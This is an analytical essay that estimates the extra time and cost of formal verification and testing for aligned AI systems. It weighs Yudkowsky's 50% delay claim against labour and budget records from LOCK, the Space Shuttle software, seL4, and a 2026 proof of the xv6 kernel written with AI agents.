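# Costs and feasibility of formal verification and testing for aligned AI systems

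## The claim that a careful AI project takes longer

An aligned AI system reliably does what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. Developers can gain confidence that a system is aligned by proving mathematically that it meets a written requirement (formal verification), by running it on many cases and watching the results, or by examining its internal parts. Builders of aircraft, operating systems and power plants have long done such work, and it has required money, staff and time. Companies compete to build AI systems, and one that does this work may finish after one that skips it, so it matters how much the work would require for AI systems and how far it is feasible.

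Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, define an "alignment tax" as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with making an unaligned one. They credit the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with dividing the possible responses into two kinds, persuading or helping developers to pay the tax and doing research that lowers it. Knowing how large the tax is helps with either response.

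### Two projects and two thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated how much time alignment would add to an AGI project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can learn and reason across many domains. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), he argued that alignment requires more code, more testing and fewer shortcuts, and therefore makes the project longer. He published the page on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, and the Alignment Forum now hosts the text.

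Yudkowsky compares two projects that have the same ideas about how to make AI capable and similar computing power. The responsible project hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and produces an aligned advanced AI. Its rival takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claims that in the ordinary case the careful project needs at least 50% more serial time, or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time that more staff or more computers cannot shorten, because each step depends on the one before.

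If the corner-cutting project takes *T* years, the careful one takes at least *T* + min(*T*/2, 2). Below four years, the minimum increase is 50%, so a one-year project becomes at least eighteen months. At four years, both thresholds give six years. Above four years, the minimum increase is two years, which is a smaller proportion of the total the longer AI takes to build. A ten-year project becomes at least twelve, an increase of only 20%.

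A success chance just above 25% means that the careful project may still fail almost three times in four, despite the extra time. The system it builds also does not have to be as powerful as the unaligned superintelligence, and in places Yudkowsky has in mind only a "Task AGI", a system for limited jobs. An aligned system as capable as the unaligned one could take even longer to build.

The page addresses readers who already accept the idea, set out in Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, that an agent of any intelligence can pursue any kind of goal. On that view, making an agent behave well takes work beyond making it intelligent. A reader who thinks alignment is trivial, or that it comes with capability, has no reason to expect the delay.

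Later in 2017 Yudkowsky repeated the thresholds in a dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, in which a security expert named Coral advises an investor in a drone company. Coral calls the figure "a very, very optimistic lower bound". The investor asks whether a careful team might be faster because good practice makes its work cleaner. Coral answers that anyone with the same tools could drop the precautions and go faster still. This is a good argument that a careful project takes longer, but it is as consistent with an extra 5% as with an extra 50%.

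### Labour, money, computing and serial time

Extra work can use up four of a project's resources. Labour is the hours people put in, usually counted in person-months or person-years. Computing is the machine time for training, testing and searching for proofs. Money pays for both, and for equipment and outside reviewers. Serial time is the calendar time a project still needs after it has hired everyone and rented every machine that could help.

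Suppose a team trains a system for three months, tests it for one, finds a fault that only retraining can remove, and then trains and tests again. This takes eight months, compared with three for a team that releases the first version without testing it. More testers might shorten the testing, and more computers might shorten the training, but the second training run cannot start until the first round of tests has found the fault.

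Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argues in *A note about differential technological development* that many people can do some alignment research in parallel, but other parts have to happen in sequence, and that these sequential parts are the bottleneck. He gives a toy model with invented numbers. Of 1,000 person-years of research, 900 can be split into five-year pieces for separate people, and the other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work. Even with unlimited staff, the project would take 25 years because of that sequential tenth of the labour.

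The distinction also shows that the claim is ambiguous. In the MIRI dialogue, both teams have identical people and resources, so any extra labour adds calendar time, even if a larger staff could have absorbed it. The 2017 page assumes only that the projects have equal ideas and computing power. A careful project with twice the staff might avoid part of the delay, and how much depends on which kinds of work cause it.

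### The argument from other engineering

Yudkowsky offers two arguments, which he labels the "outside view" and the "inside view". The outside view sets the details of AI aside and asks what usually happens when engineers face strict demands. He lists six, and says that to the best of his knowledge any one of them commonly adds at least 50% to development time:

- safety of any kind;
- robust behaviour in new one-shot contexts that nobody can test in advance;
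- robust behaviour under strong forces;
- reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure;
- resilience under strong optimization pressure, meaning a powerful search for good results that can push a system into states its designers never pictured;
- conformance to complicated details of what the user wants.

In a comment beside the list in the Arbital version, he adds that it would be unusual for a system to face two or more of these demands without such a delay. An aligned advanced AI would plausibly face all six.

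He then lists five ways a careful project takes more time. Engineers have to add whole modules, properties that must hold throughout the system, and many small local features. They spend longer shaping the system towards a complicated target. Ideas and changes pass through longer chains of approval. Tests run longer and deeper, on components as well as on the whole system. At some points the team has to give up a fast, easy solution that a careless team could use. These do not all delay the project equally, because a separate group can often build an extra module in parallel, while an approval holds up whatever depends on it.

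The support for all this consists of analogies, including space probes that nobody can repair after launch, rockets compared with aeroplanes, hospital equipment, and surgery on people compared with surgery on plants. The only real figure is that NASA wrote nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line. Yudkowsky gives no source for it, and it measures money rather than time. For OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers review its code unusually closely, he guesses at "a lot more than 50%" extra time per feature. The claim needs a comparison between projects that differ only in how much care they take, and none of the examples provides one.

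He also argues that planners are usually too optimistic. AI problems have often turned out harder than expected, as when someone assigned computer vision to two undergraduates for a summer. He also recalls an experiment in which students' "average case" forecasts matched their "best case" forecasts, and the actual results were worse than both. This is sound advice about schedules, but it applies to the corner-cutting project too. If both projects overrun by the same proportion, the ratio of their durations doesn't change. The argument supports the 50% figure only if people underestimate safety work more than other work.

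### The argument from AI design

The inside-view argument starts from the premise that a team building an AGI on a short schedule will not understand it deeply, and so will not know in advance which part will come close to failing. Yudkowsky compares the team to a Space Shuttle designer who cannot yet tell that the rubber O-ring seals will be the parts that malfunction. Builders who do not fully understand a structure can still make it stand by overbuilding it, as the Romans did with bridges that have lasted two millennia. The team likewise has to strengthen everything, including the many parts that would have held anyway.

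Yudkowsky then lists precautions such a team might take. It builds tools for monitoring the system's internal workings, perhaps including a second AI, trained on different data, that inspects the first. It refuses to use a large opaque network for any component that people need to understand. It reviews each new optimization method before use and keeps its code off rented cloud servers. People approve all major actions, which limits the system to their speed. Before deployment, the programmers question the AI at length about what it expects to happen. When something strange occurs, the team stops to find out why, whereas a careless team would try patches until the system ran again.

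Soares's companion list from July 2017, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, describes a fictional company whose nearly finished system turns out to need redesign or retraining. In one case, the programmers want an alarm for certain kinds of thought, but the system's internal representations are too opaque or too scattered for any alarm to work. In another, their attempt to block one domain of reasoning cripples the whole system because an unrelated part relied on it. Soares stresses that after detecting a fault, the team still has to take time to correct it. He later called the list narrow and warned readers against treating it as representative.

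Both lists describe work that a cautious developer might well have to do. Yudkowsky thinks his conclusion would hold even with a different list, because anyone with a concrete alignment plan will include some time-consuming precautions. That may be right, but neither author gives a measured duration for any item, so the lists can't be used to distinguish a 10% delay from a 500% one. The 50% figure is a guess based on experience. A better estimate requires looking at each kind of work (proof, testing, inspection) separately and finding out how long it has taken.

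### What the work consists of

A function that sorts a list of numbers shows the difference between a program and its specification. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3. The *program* is the series of instructions that the computer follows. The *specification* states precisely what counts as a correct result, whatever the method. For sorting, it has two parts: no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each appearing the same number of times. If the specification omits the second part, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

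A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. It takes little effort but covers only one case. A list of ten numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2³²⁰ different values, roughly a 2 followed by 96 zeros, so testers can try only a sample. In an *inspection*, someone reads the instructions and looks for mistakes, such as a loop that stops one place too early. A reader can find the cause of a fault before any test has shown the symptom, but can also overlook it. A *proof* shows by logical steps that the instructions meet the specification for every input the specification covers. In formal verification, a computer program usually checks each step.

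Tests missed a bug in TimSort, a sorting method that Tim Peters designed for Python in 2002. TimSort later became the default in Java and Android, and the computer scientists de Gouw and de Boer estimated that it ran on billions of devices. It finds stretches of the list that are already in order and records their lengths in a small table. The table can stay small as long as each length exceeds the sum of the next two, because the lengths then grow very quickly. The code checked this rule only for the last three stretches. In 2013 a group that included de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove TimSort correct, could not, and discovered that the rule was sometimes broken further back. They then constructed a list that overran the table and crashed the program.

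The group repaired the method by checking four stretches, and proved the new version correct. Python's developers adopted the repair, but Java's developers kept the old method and adjusted some tuning values. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) found a further error in Java's correction during their mathematical analysis of the algorithm, *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*.

*Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter* (Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) is a good recent record of the work such a proof takes. The project verified about 900 lines of Java against a specification of 8 lines. Guiding the proof software took some 2,500 lines of annotation, and the finished proof had a million steps, of which people carried out 4,000 by hand. The work took about four person-months. It also uncovered a fault in the original version, which never stopped when given a list that repeated a single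 value many times. Even here the guarantee rests on assumptions, for instance that the computer does not run out of memory. A proof's trusted base is everything it takes for granted in this way, including the software that checks it.

All of this relies on instructions that somebody wrote down. Developers do not write neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems, in that way. They choose a network's general structure, its data and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numerical "weights" until the network performs well. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. They can test a network much as they would test a sorting function, but when they inspect it they find numbers instead of readable steps, and nobody has an eight-line specification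 of doing what the developers intend. To repair TimSort, a group added one condition to the code. To repair a network, developers often have to train it further, which changes weights that other behaviours also use, and then repeat tests that the network had already passed.

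## What strict reliability demands have cost in other engineering

Some projects of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind recorded their hours and budgets. These records measure labour and money better than calendar time, but they give figures for several quantities he guessed at.

### A secure operating system

In 1987 the US National Computer Security Center hired Honeywell to build LOCK, an operating system for computers that hold information at several levels of secrecy. Its core had to stop data from passing from a higher level, such as "secret", to a lower one, even if a malicious program tried to leak it. The builders aimed for A1, the strictest grade in the US government's security criteria, which required a formal specification and proofs. Government contractors had to log their labour by task, and auditors checked the logs. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*,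 Smith (2001) used those logs to separate the hours spent on formal assurance from the rest.

Programmers spent 64,448 hours designing, writing and unit-testing the security-critical software. Formal assurance added another 37,581 hours, or 58%. More than half of this went into writing the security policy and the design in a specification language called Gypsy, along with thousands of lines of auxiliary theorems that the proof software needed. The team also proved that the design, though not the code itself, obeyed the policy, and searched for hidden channels through which data could leak. They began comparing the specification with the code, but finished only the data structures and two of the system's services.

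The 58% applies only to the security-critical software. LOCK also included encryption software, a version of Unix that needed no special assurance, and much general design and integration work. The high-assurance tasks added 26% to software labour as a whole. Smith thinks 58% somewhat overstates the relative cost, because it leaves out the critical software's share of general design and testing. But it understates the cost of an A1 grade, because the company could not afford to risk the official evaluation and never completed it.

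The logs also show which work found the flaws in LOCK's mechanism for keeping secrecy levels apart:

| Work | Labour hours | Share of these flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 14,866 | 21% |
| Formal specifications | 21,635 | 25% |
| Proofs | 6,729 | 25% |
| Matching specifications to code | 9,217 | 18% |
| Integration and testing | 27,395 | 11% |

The three formal tasks found 68% of the flaws. The proofs look cost-effective, but they required formal specifications, which the project had to pay for first. Testing compares poorly partly because LOCK began as a research project and its managers gave testing a low priority.

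The results changed when the company turned LOCK into a product. The Standard Mail Guard, first installed in 1994, passed email between secret and unclassified networks. Over 90 days, its developers, testers and assurance specialists found about 205 faults. The assurance specialists found 39, or 19%, and only 24 of the 205 concerned the separation of secrecy levels. Most of the others were ordinary failures that the formal specification did not cover. LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use, and about half the development effort on the Guard went into making it stable and fast. The Guard's mail software also bypassed the proven mechanism, because its purpose was to move messages between levels. Smith says this made the formal analysis irrelevant until later releases extended the policy to cover what the Guard was supposed to do.

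Smith gives no figure for the calendar time the assurance work added. Managers ran it alongside the programming, partly because they could not hire enough mathematicians to finish the formal models first, and partly because they feared a long delay would get the project cancelled. As a result, the team finished the proofs after system testing had begun. Flaws found that late required larger changes than the faults found in testing, though none seriously disrupted the project. LOCK therefore supports a labour increase of about the size Yudkowsky supposed, at least for the critical part of a system, but it doesn't show that the project took 50% longer.

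### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The Shuttle needed active control to fly during ascent and descent, so a software fault could kill the crew. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes the group that maintained its main flight program. The group had 260 people and cost $35 million a year, for a program of 420,000 lines of code. The last three versions had one known error each, and the last eleven had 17 in total. Fishman estimated that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000 errors.

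About a third of the group's work came before anyone wrote code. Programmers had to change 6,366 lines to let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, and the specification for that change ran to 2,500 pages. Programmers and testers reported to different managers. The programmers inspected their own code in formal meetings, trying to find every error before the testers did, and the testers then ran flight simulations to look for any they had missed. According to Fishman, the group found 85% of its errors before formal testing began and 99.9% before it delivered the program to NASA.

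Fishman also calls the software bug-free, which is an overstatement. James Orr, who worked on testing it, reports in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) that 2,764 errors were recorded before the first flight in 1981. When Challenger was lost in 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the code still contained more than 300 errors that engineers would find over the next 25 years. An earlier error was found by luck in September 1981, when all four main computers froze while astronauts in a simulator were practising an emergency landing in Spain. The fault appeared only if the third engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second, and the Shuttle had already flown once with it.

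The fullest account of the budget is the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). The whole effort cost about $100 million a year. About $60 million went to the development contractors and $24 million to a laboratory that tested the software with the Shuttle's hardware. Another $3.2 million paid for 24 people at outside firms to check the work independently. The laboratory and the outside checkers together took roughly a quarter of the money, not counting the contractors' own testing, which was part of the $60 million. Fishman's $35 million is lower because it covers a single contractor's group.

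NASA wanted to drop the outside checkers to save the $3.2 million they cost. The National Research Council advised against it, concluding that the process was not adequate without them. It also found that contractors gave little attention in their inspections to abnormal situations such as crew errors and hardware failures, although rare conditions were the leading cause of problems found late in testing. The process cost $100 million a year and was still weak on untested situations, which matter most for an aligned AI system.

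Each release took up to 28 months to develop, and NASA needed about one a year, so teams worked on several at once. Another six to nine months normally passed between delivery and flight, while NASA tested the complete system and trained crews on it (National Research Council, *Statistical Software Engineering*, 1996). Some of the waiting came from limited access to test computers. Orr once had to run an 18-hour test on a computer he could use for only three hours each weekend, so it took six or seven weeks. He could have finished in a day with his own computer. NASA could have removed that delay by buying more test equipment, so it does not count as serial time.

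### "100 times the cost per line"

Yudkowsky did not say which NASA projects had cost 100 times as much per line of code, but the Shuttle is the most likely candidate. Fishman says only that the Shuttle software group was among the nation's most expensive per line.

The embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle, in *Getting it Right*, puts ordinary embedded software at $20 to $40 a line for an entire project. Elsewhere, he gives $1,000 a line for the Shuttle, 25 to 50 times as much. A wiki page that shares Fishman's title, *They Write The Right Stuff*, multiplies $35 million by 20 years, divides by 420,000 lines and gets about $1,600 a line. The highest figure comes from an online discussion in which Brady (2000), in *Writing better software*, replied to a programmer who had taken a course from an IBM employee. The teacher had told the class that an IBM study put the delivered code at $5,000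 a line, which would be 125 to 250 times Ganssle's figure for ordinary software.

The National Research Council's figures show that the 1990 and 1991 releases changed 60,000 lines in total. At $100 million a year for two years, that is about $3,300 per changed line, or $2,000 counting only the development contractors' fees. These amounts are 50 to 165 times the per-line costs in Ganssle's range. But the same money also paid for retesting hundreds of thousands of unchanged lines, and none of these comparisons corrects for inflation or for the difficulty of the software.

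A ratio of 100 is therefore plausible for some ways of counting, but none of these figures comes from a study that measured it. The ratio also can't be attributed to reliability alone. Much of the Shuttle's code had to fit into computers with very little memory, and engineers wrote it in a special language that took new staff a long time to master. An ordinary project would have avoided both expenses, whatever its standard of reliability.

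### Converting effort into calendar time

COCOMO II, a cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000, gives a more typical estimate. They calibrated it on 161 completed software projects. The model predicts effort from the size of the program, then multiplies that prediction by a series of factors, including one for required reliability. This factor is 0.82 if a failure would cause only slight inconvenience, 1.00 for an ordinary project, and 1.26 if a failure could endanger human life. Moving from the lowest level to the highest increases the effort by 54% (1.26/0.82 = 1.54). This is close to Yudkowsky's 50%, but it is measured in person-months.

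The model predicts much less extra calendar time, because larger projects normally employ more people. For a typical project, its schedule grows roughly as effort to the power 0.32:

1.54^0.32 ≈ 1.15

The reliable project takes about 15% longer, with an average staff about a third larger. If it could not add staff, it would take the full 54% longer. At the model's assumed staffing, the schedule would grow by 50% only if effort rose to about three and a half times its original level. By the same conversion, LOCK's 26% increase in software labour would add about 8% to the schedule.

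There are two reasons to think 15% is too low for an advanced AI system. The reliability factor assumes a program of fixed size, but Yudkowsky expects a careful team to add whole modules for monitoring and control, which the model would account for separately as an increase in program size. The highest reliability level is also meant for software that could endanger lives, not for a system whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

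The schedule formula also applies only if a project can use the extra people. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, recalls in Communications of the ACM that when the software for the Apollo spacecraft looked likely to be late, managers added staff, which delayed it further. The team caught up only after the launchpad fire of 1967 halted the programme. New staff have to learn the system from people who would otherwise be working on it, so a careful project gains most by hiring early.

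### Levels of assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities set the requirements for each program on an aircraft according to the worst effect its failure could have. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the requirements increase from level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, to level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash. At the higher levels, developers have to trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, and have more of the results checked by someone who did not produce them.

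Testers also have to show how thoroughly their tests exercised the code. Suppose an alarm should sound if the landing gear is up and the aircraft either is flying low or has its flaps extended. At level C, the tests must execute every instruction, and one test that sets off the alarm may be enough. At level B, the tests must also make each decision come out both true and false, which takes a second test with no alarm.

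Level A adds a rule called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the alarm:

| Gear up | Flying low | Flaps extended | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in the landing gear, the first and third only in altitude, and the last two only in the flaps. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least eleven tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

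Many published estimates of DO-178C's cost come from firms that sell tools or training for it. Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson made an independent measurement in 2000, using the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. Meeting the MC/DC rule took about 40% of the total testing time, and the additional tests found important errors that tests based on the requirements had missed. The measurement was limited to one program and did not cover the rest of the certification work.

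### Paperwork and savings

Part of the cost of a certified system comes from convincing an official. LOCK's builders wrote all the documents that A1 required and still feared that the evaluators would demand expensive revisions. Ganssle reports a more extreme case involving seL4, a small operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Its developers expected a high-grade security certificate to cost about $10,000 per line of code, compared with about $700 for the proof. They had a reason to make proof look cheap, but the difference is large. An AI developer that had to satisfy only its own engineers could avoid some of this expense, but it would face much of it again if it also had to satisfy a regulator or an outside auditor.

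Careful work also saves money when it finds errors early. John Munson, a software engineer whom Fishman interviewed, estimated that 80% of the cost of ordinary software comes after programmers first write it, because they did not get it right. LOCK's engineers found several ambiguities in the government's security criteria before they wrote any code, when corrections were still cheap. An estimate that counts the hours spent on assurance but not the repairs avoided will overstate the net cost.

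This weakens the case for a 50% delay less than it might seem, because much of the saving on ordinary software comes after release, in years of maintenance. Yudkowsky's corner-cutting project finishes when it has built a superintelligence, so it may never reach the stage at which its rival's care would have produced those savings. Only savings made before the system is finished matter for his comparison, and neither LOCK nor the Shuttle can be used to measure them, because neither has a comparable project built with less care.

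### Costs that would also arise for AI

Demanding reliability brings the cost of deciding what the system must do, even when no certificate is involved. The Shuttle group wrote thousands of pages of specifications so that testers could tell a fault from intended behaviour, not to obtain a certificate. The Mail Guard's proof was correct but contributed little to the product's safety because the specification covered the wrong thing. An AI developer faces the same work with a much less definite task, since "doing what the developers intend" covers far more than keeping secret data away from an unclassified network.

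Independent checking would carry over too. At the Shuttle's scale it was cheap, with the outside firms costing about 3% of the budget, and much of it can be done during development. The MC/DC rule would not carry over in its present form, because the program that runs a neural network performs largely the same multiplications whatever the input and has few decisions for testers to exercise. What the network has learned is in its weights, so testers could satisfy the rule with a handful of inputs and learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour. They would need a different way to show that they had covered enough cases, and developers would have to pay to invent one.

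The work that follows each fault is the cost most likely to add serial time. When the Shuttle group found an error, they removed it, traced its cause, corrected whatever had allowed it to go unnoticed, and searched for similar errors elsewhere. Fishman reports that when a rounding error stopped the Shuttle's robot arm in a training simulator, engineers found eight other places in the code with the same kind of calculation. In one of them, the error could have cut off communication with the ground at a critical moment. Engineers could make that search because a person had written each calculation down. A trained network has no such text to search, so developers who find a fault have to look for related ones by testing the network or examining its internals, in addition to the retraining and retesting that a repair requires.

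## Proving ordinary software correct, by hand and with AI agents

LOCK's proofs covered only the design, but two later projects extended proof to the code. In 2009 a group in Sydney finished a proof, written almost entirely by hand, for seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2026 two researchers at MIT used AI agents to write a proof about xv6, a kernel used for teaching. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one fault in it can damage everything else on the computer. The two projects give some idea of how much AI has reduced the cost of proof and what work it still leaves to people.

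### The steps of a software proof

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) explain their work on xv6 in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* with a simple example, a counter that several processor cores share. To add one to the counter, a core loads the number from memory, adds one and stores the result. If two cores both load 7 before either stores its result, both store 8, and one addition is lost.

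The program prevents this with a lock, a word in memory that is 0 when the counter is free and 1 when a core is using it. A core takes the lock with a special instruction that writes 1 and returns the old value in one indivisible step. If the old value was 0, the core may use the counter. If it was 1, another core has the lock, so this core tries again.

A proof about this program begins with a specification, for instance that every call adds exactly one, however many cores are making calls. It also needs a model of the machine that describes what each instruction does. Real cores don't wait for one another, so the model has to let other cores, and devices such as disks, act between any two steps. If the model leaves out something real hardware does, the program can fail even though the proof is valid.

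There are far too many possible orders of events to check one by one. Whoever writes the proof looks instead for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step keeps true. For the lock, the invariant is that one of these two descriptions always holds:

- the lock is 0, and no core has the right to use the counter;
- the lock is 1, and exactly one core has that right.

The special instruction preserves the invariant. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and the core running it gains the right to use the counter. If it reads a 1, nothing changes. While a core has that right, the proof can treat its loading, adding and storing as if no other core existed.

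The author then breaks the argument into lemmas, small theorems that later steps can reuse. There is one lemma for each kind of instruction, one for taking the lock, and one for releasing it. Anyone writing a proof about another function that takes the lock can reuse the lemma for taking it without going through the instructions again.

Software called a proof assistant then checks every step. When it rejects one, the author has to find out whether the lemma lacks a condition, the invariant is too weak, or the program is wrong. Whenever someone changes the program after the proof is complete, the assistant checks everything again, and someone has to repair the proofs that no longer hold.

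### seL4, a proof by hand

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it provides only a few basic services and leaves the rest, such as disk drivers, to ordinary programs. The version that the Sydney group proved in 2009 had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines in a proof assistant called Isabelle. The fullest account of the labour is by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

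The group described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification states what each operation should achieve. An executable specification, translated automatically from a working prototype, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third level is the C code that runs. The group proved that the executable specification can do only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code can do only what the executable one allows. It follows that the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows.

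| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | about 0.5 |
| Linking the executable specification to the abstract one | 8 |
| Linking the C code to the executable specification | 3 |

The proof took 20.5 person-years, more than nine times as much labour as building the kernel. Most of these numbers are the group's own rough estimates. Finding and proving invariants took 80% of the eight person-years in the fourth row.

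Klein and colleagues think that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need only six person-years for the proof, because the tools now exist. Programming would bring the total to eight person-years, while a standard cost model predicts four for an ordinary kernel of that size. Even this favourable estimate implies 100% more labour, twice the increase Yudkowsky supposed.

Design and proof together lasted from April 2005 to July 2009. The design and proof teams worked in parallel for much of that time, but the last twenty months or so went mainly into proof. This is one of the few records of how much calendar time proof added at the end of a project, though it doesn't show how much time a larger team could have saved.

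The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of processor. Many were simple typing mistakes, though their effects included crashes and security holes. The earlier proof, between the two specifications, had led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to correct errors.

Once the group had linked the code to the abstract specification, it could prove further properties with much less effort by reasoning about the short specification instead of the code. Proving that programs cannot change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, and proving that they cannot leak information to one another took 40.7, partly because the group first had to remove choices that the specification had left open. Another two person-years went into a largely automatic check that the compiler had translated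 the C code faithfully.

The group assumed, rather than proved, that the hardware works as described and that the boot code, the assembly code and the management of the processor's caches are correct.

### The cost per line

In 2014, Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at $362 per line of code, including the kernel and the original proof. They estimated that a second kernel would cost $127 per line. Some accounts give $400, which is probably the same total rounded up. Ganssle's $700 is harder to explain, because even adding all the later proofs at the same rate brings the total to only about $500. The 2014 figures are the better ones to use because they come from the people who did the work, who also list what they counted.

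Ganssle's figure of $10,000 per line for a security certificate probably comes from a misprint in the group's 2009 paper, which Klein and colleagues later corrected to $1,000. The corrected figure is an industry rule of thumb for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. At that rate, seL4 cost a little over a third as much per line as conventional certification, rather than a fourteenth as much, as Ganssle's figures suggest. Proof still looks cheaper, especially since even the scheme's highest level does not require a formal link between design and code.

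### Changing a program after the proof

Repairing the proof often took longer than changing the kernel:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Labour to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about a day's work | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | a day's work | under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
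| Single-use permissions for replying to a message | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The reply permissions took so much work to prove because they broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a new invariant must be checked against old operations as well as new ones. Going from ten operations and ten invariants to twenty of each raises the number of combinations from 100 to 400. This is a reason to expect proofs to grow faster than specifications, although many combinations are trivial because the operation doesn't touch the data the invariant describes. But when the group added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, the prototype grew by 37% and total proof time rose by about 32%, roughly in proportion.

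The need to repair proofs also held back performance. Sending a message took 227 processor cycles in the fastest version the group had proved correct, and 188 in the fastest it had built. The group saw no fundamental obstacle to proving the faster version, but doubted that the gain was worth the work. The kernel's worst delay in responding to a device was about ten times longer than seemed achievable, because letting the kernel pause operations halfway would have required many new, hard-to-prove invariants. An AI developer who wanted to keep a proof current would likewise have to choose between redoing the proof and giving up an improvement.

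### xv6, a proof by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and work through many steps on its own. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, in their work on xv6, a Unix-like operating system. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, runs on several cores at once, and provides files, processes and a command line. It was not designed for proof, and they changed little of it apart from fixing bugs.

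The main theorem concerns what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The theorem also covers a few other commands, combinations of them, and files that have to survive a power cut. It depends on nearly everything the kernel does, including starting programs, sharing memory, handling interrupts and recovering its disk correctly.

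The proof covers the exact bytes that the compiler produced, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. For the processor, the researchers used the official model of RISC-V, a publicly available processor design. They wrote their own models of memory, devices and power failures, and compared them with a simulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor design. The 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, but the original memory model assumed that every core sees changes in the same order, and the original disk model assumed that the disk carries out requests strictly in sequence. The simulator violated both assumptions, so the researchers had to correct the models and then rework proofs that had already passed.

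The finished proof has about 1.6 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. It took 102 days, including the time spent developing the general method. The authors typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words. In many of them, they just told an agent to finish the proof of some function. The agents ran for at least 2,153 hours. About 9% of the session records are missing, so the true counts are somewhat higher. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the authors also paid for several cloud computers.

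The work uncovered 13 bugs. Ten were in the kernel, one in a text-search program, one in the official processor model, and one in software that translates the model for another proof assistant, Lean. One kernel bug let a user crash the system from inside a folder after that folder and its parent had been deleted. Another had gone unnoticed because the developers had tested xv6 only on a simulator, which starts with a particular memory feature switched on. On hardware that follows the RISC-V standard, the feature starts switched off, and the kernel could not have handled the resulting interruptions.

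Updating the proof after code changes took far less work than it had for seL4. Almost any edit to the source code moves instructions in the compiled kernel, which invalidates proofs that mention their addresses. The proof was updated to a new version of xv6 26 times. In the 25 cases with records, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. Together, these repairs used 1.8% of the agents' time. Most were mechanical, so they are weak evidence of how much work a deep change like seL4's reply permissions would take.

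### Comparing seL4 and xv6

Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not report their own hours. If both had worked on nothing else for 102 days, their labour would come to about 0.56 person-years. That is about 1/37 of the 20.5 person-years that the original seL4 proof took, and about 1/11 of the six that its developers expected a second kernel to need. The comparison with the second kernel is fairer, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could also build on mature tools, including the processor model and a logic for reasoning about shared memory. The seL4 group spent nine person-years building its own tools.

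At seL4's rate of about $140,000 per person-year, that labour and the subscriptions together cost roughly $12 per line of xv6, not counting the cloud computers. The subscriptions alone cost 45 cents per line. Both figures are far below $127, though a flat subscription may not cover what it costs to run the agents.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | practical use, with high performance | teaching |
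| Design | developed together with the proof | existing kernel, little changed |
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Interrupts while the kernel runs | only at a few chosen points | at most times |
| Devices that write directly to memory | outside the proof | included |
| Boot and assembly code | assumed correct | included |
| Leaks between programs | ruled out by a later proof, under stated conditions | not covered |

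The xv6 and seL4 proofs each go further than the other in some ways. xv6 allows much more to happen at once, which makes it harder to reason about, and its proof covers more of the hardware's behaviour. seL4 has stronger guarantees against information leaks and a calculated limit on how long its operations take, and people can use it in products.

The two people who spent the 0.56 person-years knew the program and the method unusually well. Kaashoek helped to write xv6, and both had spent years proving file systems correct. A less experienced team might have needed much longer.

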